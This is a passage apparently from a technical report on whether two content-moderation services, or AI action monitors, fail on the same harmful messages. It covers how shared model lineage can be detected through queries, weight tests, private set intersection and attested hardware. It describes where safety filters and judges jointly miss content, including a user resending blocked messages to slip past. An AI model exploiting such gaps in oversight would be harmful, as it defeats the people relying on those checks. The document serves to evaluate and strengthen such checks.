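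A high score also doesn't mean that a pair is safe, because the measure leaves out how accurate the filters are. Two independent services that each miss half of all harmful messages score the full 2 layers but together still let a quarter through. Improving one filter doesn't necessarily help either. Yang added rules that cut the rule set's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but when the rule set backed up any three of the judges, the new rules caught nothing that the combination had previously missed.

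Yang's equivalence tests didn't establish independence, even though the rules and judges missed the same actions at close to the rate predicted by multiplying their separate miss rates. The main test used the odds ratio, which compares the odds that a judge misses an action the rules missed with the odds that it misses one they caught. The ratio is 1 under independence, and Yang had set an equivalence margin of 0.5 to 2. None of the four rule-and-judge pairs passed. For three of them, the data could not have shown equivalence even if the ratio had been exactly 1. The fourth had an interval of 0.36 to 1.35, which extends below the margin's lower limit.

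A ratio below 0.5 means fewer joint misses than chance would produce, which a deployer might reasonably consider good news. If Yang had tested only the upper limit, two of the four pairs would have passed, before any correction for testing four pairs. A deployer that worries only about extra joint misses should say so before the test, because choosing to test only the upper limit after seeing the intervals would defeat the purpose of setting a margin in advance.

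Yang's second margin required phi to be between −0.30 and 0.30. All four pairs passed, but so did a pair of judges whose misses clearly overlapped, so Yang rejected the margin as too loose. The homework chatbot's phi of 0.23 is also within this margin, even though six times as many messages get past both services as would if their misses were independent.

### Why sorting by difficulty doesn't reveal the cause

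Once the deployer knows that its two services miss the same messages, it will want to know why. If the messages are hard to classify, a third service may miss them too. If the two vendors used the same training data, replacing one vendor might help. To investigate the cause, the deployer could try sorting the messages by difficulty and checking whether the services fail independently within each group.

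The answer depends on how the deployer measures difficulty. Suppose it sorts the 2,000 messages into hard and easy twice, once using ratings from people and once using a third classifier. The table gives invented results for both methods. Each prediction assumes that A and B fail independently within the hard messages and within the easy ones.

| Difficulty rated by | Hard messages | A's misses, hard and easy | B's misses, hard and easy | Joint misses predicted |
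|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 200 | 64 and 36 | 56 and 24 | 18.4 |
| Third classifier | 500 | 70 and 30 | 60 and 20 | 8.8 |

If the two services' misses were independent across the whole set, we would expect 4 joint misses. They have 24, which is 20 more than expected. For the same services and messages, difficulty as rated by people explains 14.4 of the extra misses (72%), while difficulty as rated by the classifier explains 4.8 (24%).

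If the measure of difficulty is crude, messages within each group will still differ in difficulty, and the deployer may mistake the effect of those differences for a sign of shared lineage. If the third classifier learned from the same data as A and B, it will do badly on the same messages, and an effect of shared lineage will look like difficulty. People's ratings of difficulty can't fully separate the two effects either, because two services may do badly on a hard kind of message partly because their shared training data contained few examples of it.

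Yang ran into this problem with real data. Difficulty seemed to explain between 31.8% and 61.8% of the judges' extra joint misses, depending on which other filters Yang used to rate the actions and whether requests for human review counted as misses. Yang concluded that the data could not determine the share. Sorting can still show the deployer which kinds of message get past both services and help it decide what to fix first.

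### Versions, dates and repeated calls

The joint miss rate applies to the model versions that answered during the test, which may not be the ones the deployer requested. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one judge, but the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered in 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the switch was the version name attached to each reply. The older version handled 79% of the dangerous actions in one collection and 32% in another, so comparing the collections partly meant comparing the two versions.

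Changing a model's version can greatly change how much it misses. In Yang's main test, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in a later run with the version held fixed. Some of that difference may come from other changes in how Yang collected the verdicts. The overlap in misses varied less than the separate miss rates, and in both runs the judges shared many misses with each other and few with the rules.

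Customers of OpenAI's moderation service can request "omni-moderation-latest", a name that doesn't identify a fixed version. The deployer should record any version information each service returns and send each message to both services on the same day. The deployer should also shuffle the messages first, so that an unnoticed update is less likely to affect only one kind of content.

Sending the same content repeatedly shows how much a service's verdicts vary even without a known update. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, sent 3,121 Wikipedia articles to OpenAI's moderation service every week during the summer of 2025. They found no shift in its behaviour between public updates, but 92 articles (2.95%) got different verdicts on different dates. Some of these articles may have scored close to the threshold, and others may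 have got different verdicts because the researchers also included results from the older version of the service.

A 3% rate of change would be large for the homework chatbot's services. If A's verdict changed on 60 of the 2,000 messages between two runs, with equal numbers going each way, 30 of its 100 misses would be different messages in the second run. The first run would still give a fair estimate for students who send each message once. A student who keeps resending a blocked message would get more chances to get it through, even without rewording it.

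Services that prompt a general language model may vary more from call to call. After Dai and colleagues noticed that GPT-4.1 had started refusing to repeat certain articles about abortion, they retried a related article that it had not previously refused. It refused 75 times out of 100, so a single call would have been misleading whether or not the model refused.

Over longer periods, updates can make an old result useless. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used Perspective API to rescore about 100,000 text snippets that it had first scored by September 2020. With the same threshold, the API rated 11,676 of them toxic in February 2023, down from 21,744. They recommend dating every score and regularly rescoring a control set. The homework chatbot's deployer could send a few hundred of its test messages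 to both services each week. If more verdicts change than it would expect from the repeated calls, it should run the full test again, preferably with some new messages, since students' slang changes too.

The 1.2% is therefore the joint miss rate for messages like those 2,000, at the thresholds the deployer set and with the service versions running on those dates. If the deployer later changes only a threshold, it can recount the joint misses from the recorded scores without sending the messages again, as long as it doesn't use the same messages to choose the new threshold.

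## Can queries reveal that two services share a model or training data?

A deployer that finds 24 joint misses among 2,000 harmful messages knows how often its two services fail together, but not whether they share a model. Sorting the messages by difficulty won't show whether they do. More queries can provide some evidence, mainly by showing whether the services make the same unusual mistakes.

### Why unusual mistakes matter most

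Historians face a similar problem when an original text is lost and only handwritten copies survive. A common word that two copies both get right is no evidence of where they came from. But if both leave out the same odd half-sentence, one scribe probably copied the other, or both copied a manuscript that already had the gap. A shared mistake is weaker evidence if many scribes would make it on their own. The method for tracing language models in *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) is named after the family trees that historians draw from such shared errors.

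The same reasoning works for classifiers. Nearly every classifier flags a blunt threat, so we learn almost nothing about two services' lineage when both flag one. But suppose 2% of unrelated classifiers flag a harmless question about pruning roses, while 60% of the classifiers fine-tuned from one model do. If a hosted service flags the question, the odds that it descends from that model go up by a factor of 30. Flagging a second message of this kind would raise the odds again, though by less if classifiers misclassify both messages for the same reason.

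Unrelated classifiers can make the same error on a difficult input, just as unrelated scribes can make the same slip. To tell whether services inherited their shared errors from a common model or training data, a tester needs to know how often unrelated classifiers make each error.

### Tracing language models through their answers

In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) query two language models to test whether one derives from the other. They send the same short random prompts to the suspected derivative, its possible parent and a set of unrelated control models, and compare only the first token of each response. The test identifies a parent only if its tokens match the suspected derivative's significantly more often than every control's do. A statistical correction keeps the overall risk of a chance finding at 5%, however many controls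 there are.

The test was tried on two collections of open models. One had 100 derived models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and ten possible parents; the other had 383 smaller derived models and 57 possible parents. With 3,000 prompts per model, the test identified 80% to 90% of the derivations, and 90% to 95% of the parents it reported were correct.

On the second collection, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised the share of derivations found from 56% to 77%, but lowered the share of reported derivations that were correct from 95% to 92%. The extra prompts had detected real similarities between models that were not parent and child, so even a highly significant similarity does not prove that one model was derived from the other.

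The choice of controls mattered much more. With only four controls picked at random, 55% of the reports were correct on the first collection and fewer than 10% on the second, which included specialised models for fields such as medicine and coding. If all the controls are general models, any two coding models look related. A test of a content-safety service therefore needs other safety classifiers as controls.

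Stemma relies more directly on unusual mistakes. It starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions and picks 40 that the known model gets wrong. For each one, the known model must choose the same wrong option by a wide margin, regardless of the order of the options, and an unrelated model must rarely choose it. Measuring the margin requires the known model's token scores, the likelihood it assigns to each possible next token, but the suspect only has to return text.

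In one comparison, selecting the questions made it easier to distinguish a derived model from an unrelated one. On 40 random questions, a model derived from Qwen-2.5-7B gave the same answer as its parent 32 times, and an unrelated model did so 21 times. On 40 selected questions, the derived model matched the parent 39 times and the unrelated model 10 times.

Zhang and colleagues tested 770 pairs of models, of which 98 were related. Stemma detected 87.8% of the related pairs at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated ones. It detected 93.5% in a second test of 1,260 pairs, which varied the system prompts, sampling settings and other details of how the models ran.

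They also retested the first-token method. It found 81.6% of the related pairs at the same 1% rate when every model received plain prompts, but only 19.4% when some received chat-formatted prompts instead. This is a serious problem for testing hosted services, because customers usually can't see what text the vendor wraps around their messages.

All the models in these tests were open, the largest had 14 billion parameters, and nobody had tried to hide a model's origins. Zhang and colleagues warn against using Stemma's score as the only basis for an accusation. The larger obstacle for a deployer is that a moderation API doesn't answer multiple-choice questions, so a question about history would only return low harm scores.

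### Do differences in writing predict shared failure?

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, test whether models whose outputs are built differently also fail on different questions. This is closer to the deployer's question than lineage, which they don't try to establish.

Researchers collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, about 190,000 answers in all. They compared pairs of answers by compressing them separately and then together. If two answers compressed together take up little more space than one alone, they share many patterns. Some of this similarity comes from using the same characters at the same rates, so the researchers scrambled the characters in every answer, repeated the measurement and removed the similarity that character rates could explain. The rest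 reflects how the models arrange their text.

They then compared this distance with how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answers on ten benchmarks. After controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning, models that were further apart tended to share fewer errors, with an average rank correlation of −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). The estimate was negative on all ten benchmarks, but the interval included zero on six.

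The correlation is real but small, and leaves about 95% of the remaining variation in ranks unexplained. The most distant fifth of pairs had about half the excess agreement of the closest fifth, but still shared more wrong answers than chance would predict. The outcome also depends partly on whether two models choose the same wrong answer. As with the leaderboard results, this has no counterpart in moderation.

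The method needs free-text output, so it can't work on a service that returns only scores. It might help a vendor choose between base models. A deployer with two finished services would learn more by counting the items both miss.

### Fingerprinting classifiers with limited outputs

A tester can sometimes identify an image classifier from very little output. In *FBI*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) used ordinary photographs and only the top label that each classifier returned. To recognise unseen modified versions of a classifier, they reduced every answer to right or wrong, the same form as a deployer's record of misses, and measured how well one classifier's pattern of right and wrong answers predicted the other's.

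Researchers tested 35 original models and 1,046 variants, made by changes such as compressing the model, retraining it slightly or altering its input images. With 100 random photographs, they recognised 79% of the variants while wrongly matching 5% of unrelated models. When they chose the photographs so that the known model got 70% of them wrong, the figure rose to 91%. With 500 photographs chosen the same way, it reached 98.7%.

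The method fails on classifiers that are almost always right, because they make too few errors to compare. A tester who wants 70 errors from a moderation service that errs on 1% of messages has to find and label about 7,000 messages.

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) went further in *Queries, Representation & Detection* and sent only images that the known classifier got wrong. This simple test matched or beat most of the more complicated methods they compared it with. The table shows its results with 100 queries, again with a 5% false-match rate.

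| How the suspect came from the known classifier | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Direct copy | 100% |
| Copy with further training | 100% |
| Copy with some weights removed | 91% |
| New model trained on the known classifier's probabilities | 78% |
| New model trained only on its labels | 46% |

The last two rows are the closest to the case of two vendors using the same teacher model. Even in these favourable conditions, the test missed more than half of the models that had learned only from another model's labels, although it found 92% when the training images included deliberately altered ones. Sharing weights was much easier to detect than sharing labels.

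These image classifiers also chose among at least ten labels, so two unrelated ones could both mislabel an image and still disagree. A moderation verdict has only one wrong answer, so a shared error is weaker evidence of a shared model or training data. OpenAI's thirteen scores contain more information than a verdict. Azure's severity levels are coarser than those scores, with four levels per category for text by default.

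In *Peering Behind the Shield*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) also tried identification on safety classifiers. They correctly determined whether a chatbot was using a given open guard model in all their main tests. Their test for the original Llama Guard also flagged both versions of Aegis-Guard, which were fine-tuned from it. They took an attacker's perspective, had the candidate models' weights, and left fully proprietary classifiers to future work.

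### Comparing a hosted service with an open model

The most practical test for a deployer is to run the suspected model locally and compare it with the hosted service. *AgentProv* (2026) uses this method to check whether companies host the open model they claim to. It compares which of several equivalent tools each model chooses, on the theory that a host's added instructions change these choices less than they change wording.

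Suppose the homework chatbot's deployer suspects that service B runs on Llama Guard 3. If its contract allows the test, it can proceed as follows:

1. Download Llama Guard 3 and several open classifiers with other base models to act as controls. *ExpGuard* lists two suitable ones: WildGuard, built on Mistral-7B, and ShieldGemma, built on Google's Gemma 2.
2. Divide the controls into two groups.
3. Run Llama Guard 3 and the first group on several thousand ordinary messages, both harmful and harmless, that people have labelled.
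4. Keep the messages that Llama Guard 3 gets wrong and the first group gets right.
5. Send those messages to service B, and run the second group on them.
6. Count how many of Llama Guard 3's errors each one repeats.
7. Do the same with a service known to use Llama Guard 3, such as Cloudflare's Guardrails.

The deployer needs two groups of controls. The selection removed every message that the classifiers in the first group got wrong, so they can't repeat any of the selected errors, and comparing service B with them would make almost any service look related to Llama Guard 3. The last step checks whether the test can identify the model through another company's interface.

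Here are invented results for 60 misses and 60 false alarms:

| Classifier | Misses repeated | False alarms repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's Guardrails | 56 | 57 |
| Service B | 33 | 30 |
| Control from the second group | 7 | 9 |
| Another control from the second group | 9 | 5 |

Service B repeats 63 of the 120 errors, and the closer control repeats 16. Under the kind of test that Nikolić and colleagues use, the choice of messages alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a billion times. But that calculation covers only these two controls. If service B were no more closely related to Llama Guard 3 than the controls are, it would still rank above both a third of the time. With nineteen controls, it would rank first one time in twenty. Finding nineteen unrelated safety classifiers may be difficult, since many open ones come from the same few model families.

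Counting misses and false alarms separately helps rule out a difference in thresholds. If service B were simply more lenient than the controls, it would repeat more of the misses but fewer of the false alarms. In the example it repeats more of both, which a difference in thresholds can't explain.

If the service returns scores, the deployer can also compare how it ranks the messages. Changing the threshold doesn't affect the ranking, nor does rescaling the scores in a way that preserves their order. If service B ran Llama Guard 3 unchanged and returned its probability of "unsafe", B's scores should be nearly identical to Llama Guard 3's, which would be close to conclusive evidence that B uses that model.

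The results for service B are well below Cloudflare's, so it is probably not running an unchanged copy, but it could be running a fine-tuned version. The deployer can find out how fine-tuned versions perform in this test by trying it on open models whose history it knows. It can check how many of the original Llama Guard's unusual errors Aegis-Guard repeats, and how closely WildGuard and MD-Judge, which share only a base model as far as is known, resemble each other. If WildGuard and MD-Judge look no more alike than two unrelated classifiers, the test is too weak to detect a shared base model.

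The deployer can also compare its two services directly. Godinot and colleagues' method of choosing errors needs only queries to the known model, so service A can take the place of Llama Guard 3. The deployer collects messages that A gets wrong and open classifiers get right, and checks whether B repeats those errors more often than other classifiers do. The deployer doesn't have to guess which model the services might share. In the earlier test, B repeated 24 of A's 100 misses. An unchanged copy at the same threshold would have repeated nearly all of them, so the two services are probably not running the same classifier, though they could still share a base model.

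### What a match or a mismatch means

A strong match on unusual errors is good evidence that two services share some lineage, but it doesn't identify what they share. Service B may be a fine-tuned Llama Guard 3, or its vendor may have trained another model on the same examples or on Llama Guard 3's verdicts. Comparisons with classifiers that share only one of these elements could narrow the possibilities, if such classifiers exist.

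If two services repeat many of the known labelling mistakes in a public dataset and the controls don't, both vendors may have trained on that dataset. This is a plausible extension of the manuscript method but not an established test, and a classifier trained on millions of examples may not retain the error in any one label.

A mismatch is much harder to interpret, because fine-tuning may have corrected the errors the deployer was looking for. The vendor may also have changed the policy, added a filter in front of the model or combined the model with a second classifier. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of guardrails, concludes that two text-only classifiers never received the images in its tests. The researchers could tell because they ran those classifiers themselves. The study does not conclude the same about a hosted service that a deployer can't inspect, and notes that a system might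 extract text from an image before classifying it.

Even a host that uses the model it advertises may produce different results. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that honest providers use different sampling settings and default instructions. In *Ventor-QTest* (2026), all six third-party routes differed from the official endpoint in a strict twelve-prompt test, while the official endpoint matched itself. *KBF* (2026) therefore describes its fingerprints as belonging to the service a customer reaches, not to the weights alone. These three projects test text-generation services, but a moderation vendor can also change a classifier's instructions or split up long messages.

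The deployer may also have tested the wrong candidate. Ruling out an unchanged Llama Guard 3 does not rule out Qwen3Guard or a closed model. The deployer could query a closed base model through its developer's API, but a general model with a moderation prompt may make quite different errors from a classifier fine-tuned from that model.

The deployer should therefore report a mismatch as "we found no match with these candidates", not as a finding that the services have separate lineages. It should also report the result for Cloudflare's Guardrails or another known relative.

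None of these methods can directly detect a shared labelling contractor or policy definition. Suppose both services allow advice on extreme dieting. The vendors may have hired the same labelling firm, copied the same list of hazards, or decided separately that such advice was acceptable. The verdicts could be identical in all three cases. The deployer needs the vendors' instructions or records to tell these cases apart.

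### What contracts allow

Some of these tests could breach a vendor's terms. OpenAI's 2025 terms prohibited customers from reverse engineering its services or trying to discover their "underlying components", except where the law overrides the ban. Microsoft had a similar rule for its generative AI services. Vendors revise their terms, so a deployer should check the version that applies to its contract.

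Counting joint misses is ordinary quality testing and seems unlikely to break such a rule. Comparing a service's errors with Llama Guard 3's is riskier because the purpose is to find out which model the service contains. A vendor could argue that this is an attempt to discover an underlying component, even if the deployer sends only ordinary messages. The risk of comparing services A and B directly is less clear, since the deployer may be able to reuse results from the joint-miss test. Sending inputs designed to single out a particular model is the most likely to break the rule.

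Other terms restrict what customers can do with the results. AWS's service terms have allowed benchmarks, but customers who disclose them have had to include "all information necessary to replicate" the test. Those customers have also had to let AWS benchmark their products. Google Cloud has set similar conditions for public disclosure. For the homework chatbot, this could require handing over students' messages, which privacy law may not allow. The vendor could also train on the messages, which would make them unsuitable for later tests. The deployer should ask whether showing the results to a regulator or business customer counts as disclosure.

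The law gives testers limited protection. The EU's software directive lets a person with the right to use a copy of a program observe and test how it works, even if the contract forbids it. Customers of a hosted service normally don't receive a copy, so it is doubtful that they can rely on this. In the United States, the Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the main computer-crime statute, but that policy doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account.

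In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed broader protection. They asked AI companies to promise not to sue researchers who do good-faith safety research and follow rules for reporting what they find, and not to suspend their accounts. They suggested that independent reviewers could decide who qualifies. Later that year, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for research into the trustworthiness of AI, partly because many obstacles came from companies' terms and account rules, which an exemption wouldn't change.

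Those proposals focus on finding harmful behaviour, so a customer who wants to know which model a vendor uses might not qualify. It is safer to get written permission before the test. The permission should explicitly cover the comparison with open models, specify who may see the results, and allow the deployer to repeat the test after an update.

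## What could an auditor with confidential access establish?

An auditor with confidential access to the vendors of services A and B can examine their weights, training logs, datasets and contracts directly, instead of inferring their contents from shared errors. The auditor may tell the homework chatbot's deployer only the conclusions. Examining this material can settle whether the services share a base model. Shared data and labels are harder to rule out, because that depends on which records each vendor and its suppliers kept.

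### Comparing the weights

If both vendors run a published model unchanged, or add LoRA weights to it, the auditor only needs to compare hashes of the base model's files. Full fine-tuning changes the hashes, so the auditor needs a statistical test, such as the one in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025).

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units. Their numbering is arbitrary, since a developer could renumber them, along with their connections, without changing any output. Training starts from random weights, so chance decides which unit responds to insults, for example. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but leaves them in place. If unit 1 in A's model most resembles unit 1 in B's, unit 2 resembles unit 2 and so on, the two models were almost certainly trained from the same starting weights. Unrelated models with only four units would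 line up this way once in 24 times, and those with ten would do so once in 3.6 million times.

The test's result is a p-value, the probability of a match at least as close as the one observed if the models had separate random starts. In the simplest version, the auditor shuffles one model's units 99 times and compares each shuffled copy with the other model. If the original order matches better than all 99 copies, the p-value is 0.01. A faster version pairs each unit with its closest counterpart in the other model, measures how well the pairs preserve the original order, and combines the results from all the layers.

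Zhu and colleagues compared 21 models with the same architecture, which gave 210 pairs, 69 of them related. The faster version of their test gave negligible p-values for all 69 related pairs. One of the related models was Llama 2 trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself.

The p-values are exact only if the models share an architecture, the random starting weights are drawn without regard to a unit's position, and the training method treats all units alike, as standard methods do. The last two conditions need to hold for only one of the models, so unusual training by the other vendor can't cause a false accusation. That vendor could still hide a real link, for example by renumbering the units after fine-tuning.

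A second test doesn't give exact p-values, but it works even if a model's units have been renumbered or the two models have different architectures. It matches one model's units to the other's twice, using a different set of weights each time, and checks whether the two matchings agree. Any renumbering should change both sets of weights in the same way. Zhu and colleagues got results close to zero for every related pair they tried, while the results for 141 unrelated pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be. An auditor comparing services built on GPT-4o and Ministral 8B would probably need this test.

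In both tests, "independent" refers only to the models' random starting weights. Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same architecture, method and dataset, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. The tests showed no reliable sign of a link, which is correct under that definition, but a deployer would hardly want to rely on the pair as two separate checks. A model trained on another model's outputs also counts as independent. The auditor can therefore use these tests to detect shared weights, but not shared data, labels or teacher models.

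### What the order of training reveals

The auditor may be unable to get both sets of weights, for instance because a vendor rents its base model from another company. If the developer of one model recorded the order in which it used its training examples, the auditor can try a method from *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025). A palimpsest is a parchment that has been erased and written over, with the old text still faintly visible.

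Language models partly memorise their training examples, and later examples partly overwrite earlier ones, so by the end of training a model predicts the later examples slightly better. Developers usually shuffle their data, so an unrelated model should not show the same difference. If another model does, it was probably derived from that training run.

The effect is tiny, with correlations between 0.001 and 0.1, but it becomes clear over many examples. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models, using 100,000 tokens of training text for one family and 5 million for the other. The p-value was at most one in 100 million in all but six cases. They also found strong evidence that pythia-2.8b-deduped, a widely used research model, had been trained on a different version of its dataset from the one documented, so an auditor who relied on the documentation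 would have got the training data wrong.

This version of the test needs the probabilities that the suspected model assigns to words, or at least its next-word predictions. A moderation API returns neither, but a vendor could let the auditor run the model behind it. This version won't work if the vendor has replaced the part of the model that predicts words with one that outputs only harm scores.

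When only text from the suspected model is available, there are two options:

| Method | What the tester does | Text needed |
|---|---|---|
| Without retraining | Checks whether phrases in the text match later training examples more often than earlier ones | Several hundred thousand tokens or more |
| With retraining | Repeats the last part of training with the data reshuffled, then checks whether the original model finds the text more predictable than the new copies do | A few hundred tokens |

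The first figure may be optimistic. In the main experiment, the median p-value was still 0.3 with 640,000 tokens of text and fell to 0.025 with 1.28 million. The second method worked with 320 tokens on very small models, but repeating even 1% of a large model's training is expensive. An auditor might use the second method to check whether A's base model generated the synthetic messages in B's training data, but that would be a new use, and editing by B's staff could weaken the trace.

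Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer unwilling to disclose all its training data could disclose the order of one part, such as its Wikipedia articles. If the developer shuffled the whole collection, the articles are also in random order, so a third party can run the same test on them and get a valid p-value. With fewer examples, the test is more likely to miss a real link. The third party needs proof that the order was recorded before the dispute. Otherwise, the developer could query the suspected model and then invent an order that matches its answers.

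This method doesn't detect shared data either. A model trained on nearly the same texts in a different order showed almost no correlation.

### Comparing datasets without showing them

The vendors could give the auditor their fine-tuning data. If they won't, they can use private set intersection, which finds the items two lists share without revealing the rest. *PyVertical* (2021) uses a common version based on the Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a standard way for two parties to agree on a secret.

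Each vendor converts every message to a number by a public rule and raises the number to a secret power. The vendors then exchange the results, and each raises the other's numbers to its own secret power. The order of the two steps doesn't matter, so identical messages end up as identical numbers. In this toy example, A's secret power is 3, B's is 5, and both keep only the remainder after dividing by 23:

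| Vendor | Message | Number | After own power | After both powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | How do I shoplift? | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| A | Write a threat to my teacher | 3 | 4 | **12** |
| A | Where can I buy pills? | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| B | Write a threat to my teacher | 3 | 13 | **12** |
| B | How do I pick a lock? | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| B | Tell me a racist joke | 16 | 6 | 9 |

The only number in both final lists is 12, so the vendors share one message. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can feasibly work out the secret powers. If the vendors shuffle the final lists and send them only to the auditor, the auditor learns how many messages match but not what they say. The vendors may still learn how long each other's lists are, which *Private Set Intersection* (2019) notes is hard to hide. Large datasets shouldn't be an obstacle, since *DP-PSI* (2022) describes a version that scales to billions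 of items.

The method finds only exact matches. "How do I shoplift?" and "how can I steal from a shop" become unrelated numbers, as do a message and its translation. Vendors can remove differences in capital letters and punctuation beforehand, or compare short runs of words instead of whole messages, but the method will still miss a thorough paraphrase. It will also miss a shared teacher model. If GPT-4.1 labelled 50,000 messages for A and 50,000 different ones for B, the lists would have nothing in common, even though one model's mistakes had shaped both services.

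A vendor can also leave data out of its list. *ZKPROV* (2025) describes a way for a vendor to prove that it trained a model on a particular dataset without revealing the dataset's contents. But to show separate lineage, the vendor needs to prove that it didn't use certain data. *Training Witnesses* (2026) presents a method that can provide evidence of this, but the method relies on evidence from each step of training. Vendors that didn't collect that evidence during training can't use the method for their current classifiers.

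### Contracts, guidelines and the conclusion

The auditor mostly has to read documents to check labels and policies. Contracts and invoices can show whether both vendors hired the same labelling firm, and staff records may show whether the same people worked for both. Bills and request logs can show which teacher models each vendor used. Comparing the vendors' labelling instructions may show why both services allow, for example, advice on extreme dieting.

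The deployer should agree in advance on how much detail it will receive. "Separate lineage" as a one-line verdict could hide the fact that the auditor had no records for half the questions. Here is an invented example of a more useful result:

| Part of the lineage | Auditor's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Base model | No shared weights found |
| Base model's training data | Unknown; neither developer gave access |
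| Fine-tuning messages | 3% of A's messages also appear in B's data |
| Labels | Same teacher model for self-harm, different ones for other categories |
| Policy | Both adapted the same public list of hazards |

The deployer could then collect more self-harm messages for its own test, since the shared teacher makes both services more likely to miss the same ones. The vendors may object to this much detail, because each could learn something about its competitor if the deployer passed it on.

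### Is the audited model the one customers reach?

A vendor could show the auditor one model and serve another, or update the service a week later. One remedy is attested hardware, a processor that runs software in a protected area and signs a statement of exactly what it has loaded. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system of this kind:

1. The auditor loads encrypted test code and data into the protected area, and the vendor loads its encrypted model.
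2. The hardware runs the test and signs the result together with hashes of the model, code and data.
3. The signed result goes into a public log.
4. When a customer later sends a message, the protected area checks that the model's hash matches the audited one and returns a signed statement with the answer.

Neither side sees the other's secrets. Changing the model changes its hash, so customers would notice an update. For a moderation service, the signed statement should also cover the instructions, any code that splits up long messages, and every model that contributes to a verdict.

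The prototype ran a compressed version of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model without a GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on similar hardware without protection and $0.12 on an ordinary GPU. The protected version is far too expensive for live traffic but not for an audit. Screening 2,000 messages of 200 tokens each would cost about $23 and take one machine two and a half days.

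GPUs with built-in protection have since made live use much more practical. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports a 4–8% loss in throughput on NVIDIA's H100. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Confidential.ai, 2026) reports a loss on the newer B200 of 1–3% with careful configuration and 30–40% with standard software. Confidential.ai probably has a commercial interest in the lower figure.

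Attested hardware can also record how a vendor made a model. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can sign a statement linking a fine-tuned model to its base model and training data without disclosing any of them. The system added less than 11% to the running time of common operations. Two vendors that used it could later give an auditor signed evidence of their starting points, but the system can't reconstruct the history of a classifier they have already trained.

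All of this depends on trusting the hardware maker. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a manufacturer could secretly help someone produce false statements, and *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) describes an attack that let researchers forge such statements on some AMD chips. The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues ran on AWS hardware, so an auditor who used it to check Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails would be relying on Amazon to vouch for itself.

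Cryptographic proofs avoid this problem. In a zero-knowledge proof, the vendor publishes a commitment to its weights, a short code that fixes them without revealing them. It then proves mathematically that the committed model produced a given result. The proofs are slow to generate:

| Method | What the vendor proves | Time to generate the proof |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One answer from a 7-billion-parameter model | 388 seconds |
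| zkLLM | One pass through a 13-billion-parameter model | 803 seconds, after 986 seconds for the commitment |
| zkLLMPoT | A model's score on texts the auditor chose | 41–59 seconds at 1.1–1.5 billion parameters, 131 seconds at 13 billion |

The first row comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the second from *DiFR* (2025), which calls the overhead of such proofs prohibitive for language models. A classifier is an easier case than a chatbot because its verdict may be only a word or two long. If each verdict takes 388 seconds to prove, a vendor could prove 200 in about 22 hours, which is fast enough for a spot check but not for live traffic. *Towards Verifiable AI* also proposes a method that takes milliseconds but reveals a small part of the model's weights with each proof.

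*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) requires the vendor to commit to its model before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the vendor can't adjust the model to pass. The reported times cover the model's main operations, not a complete run of the system. The paper leaves out the training history because proving every training step would take too much computation. An earlier system needed about 15 minutes to prove each step for a much smaller image classifier. A vendor can therefore more easily prove how its model performs than where the model came from.

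### What existing audits cover

Vendors already buy audits, but for a different purpose. A SOC 2 report gives an accounting firm's opinion on one company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over matters such as availability and privacy. It might give a lineage auditor some confidence in the vendor's access logs, but it doesn't normally identify the vendor's base model.

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation, comes closer. Its controls cover data provenance and supplier relationships, so a certified vendor should have some of the records that a lineage audit needs. But certification covers one organisation's management system and doesn't involve comparing its records with a competitor's. Proposals for auditing frontier AI (the most capable models) also tend to call for assessing one developer or model at a time, including the proposal by Schnabl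 and colleagues.

The newest commitments follow the same pattern. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord with the White House. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord calls for internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor to assess whether they work, and oversight by an independent board committee. The controls are meant to monitor models' capabilities and alignment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks.

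In December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. No date has been set for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

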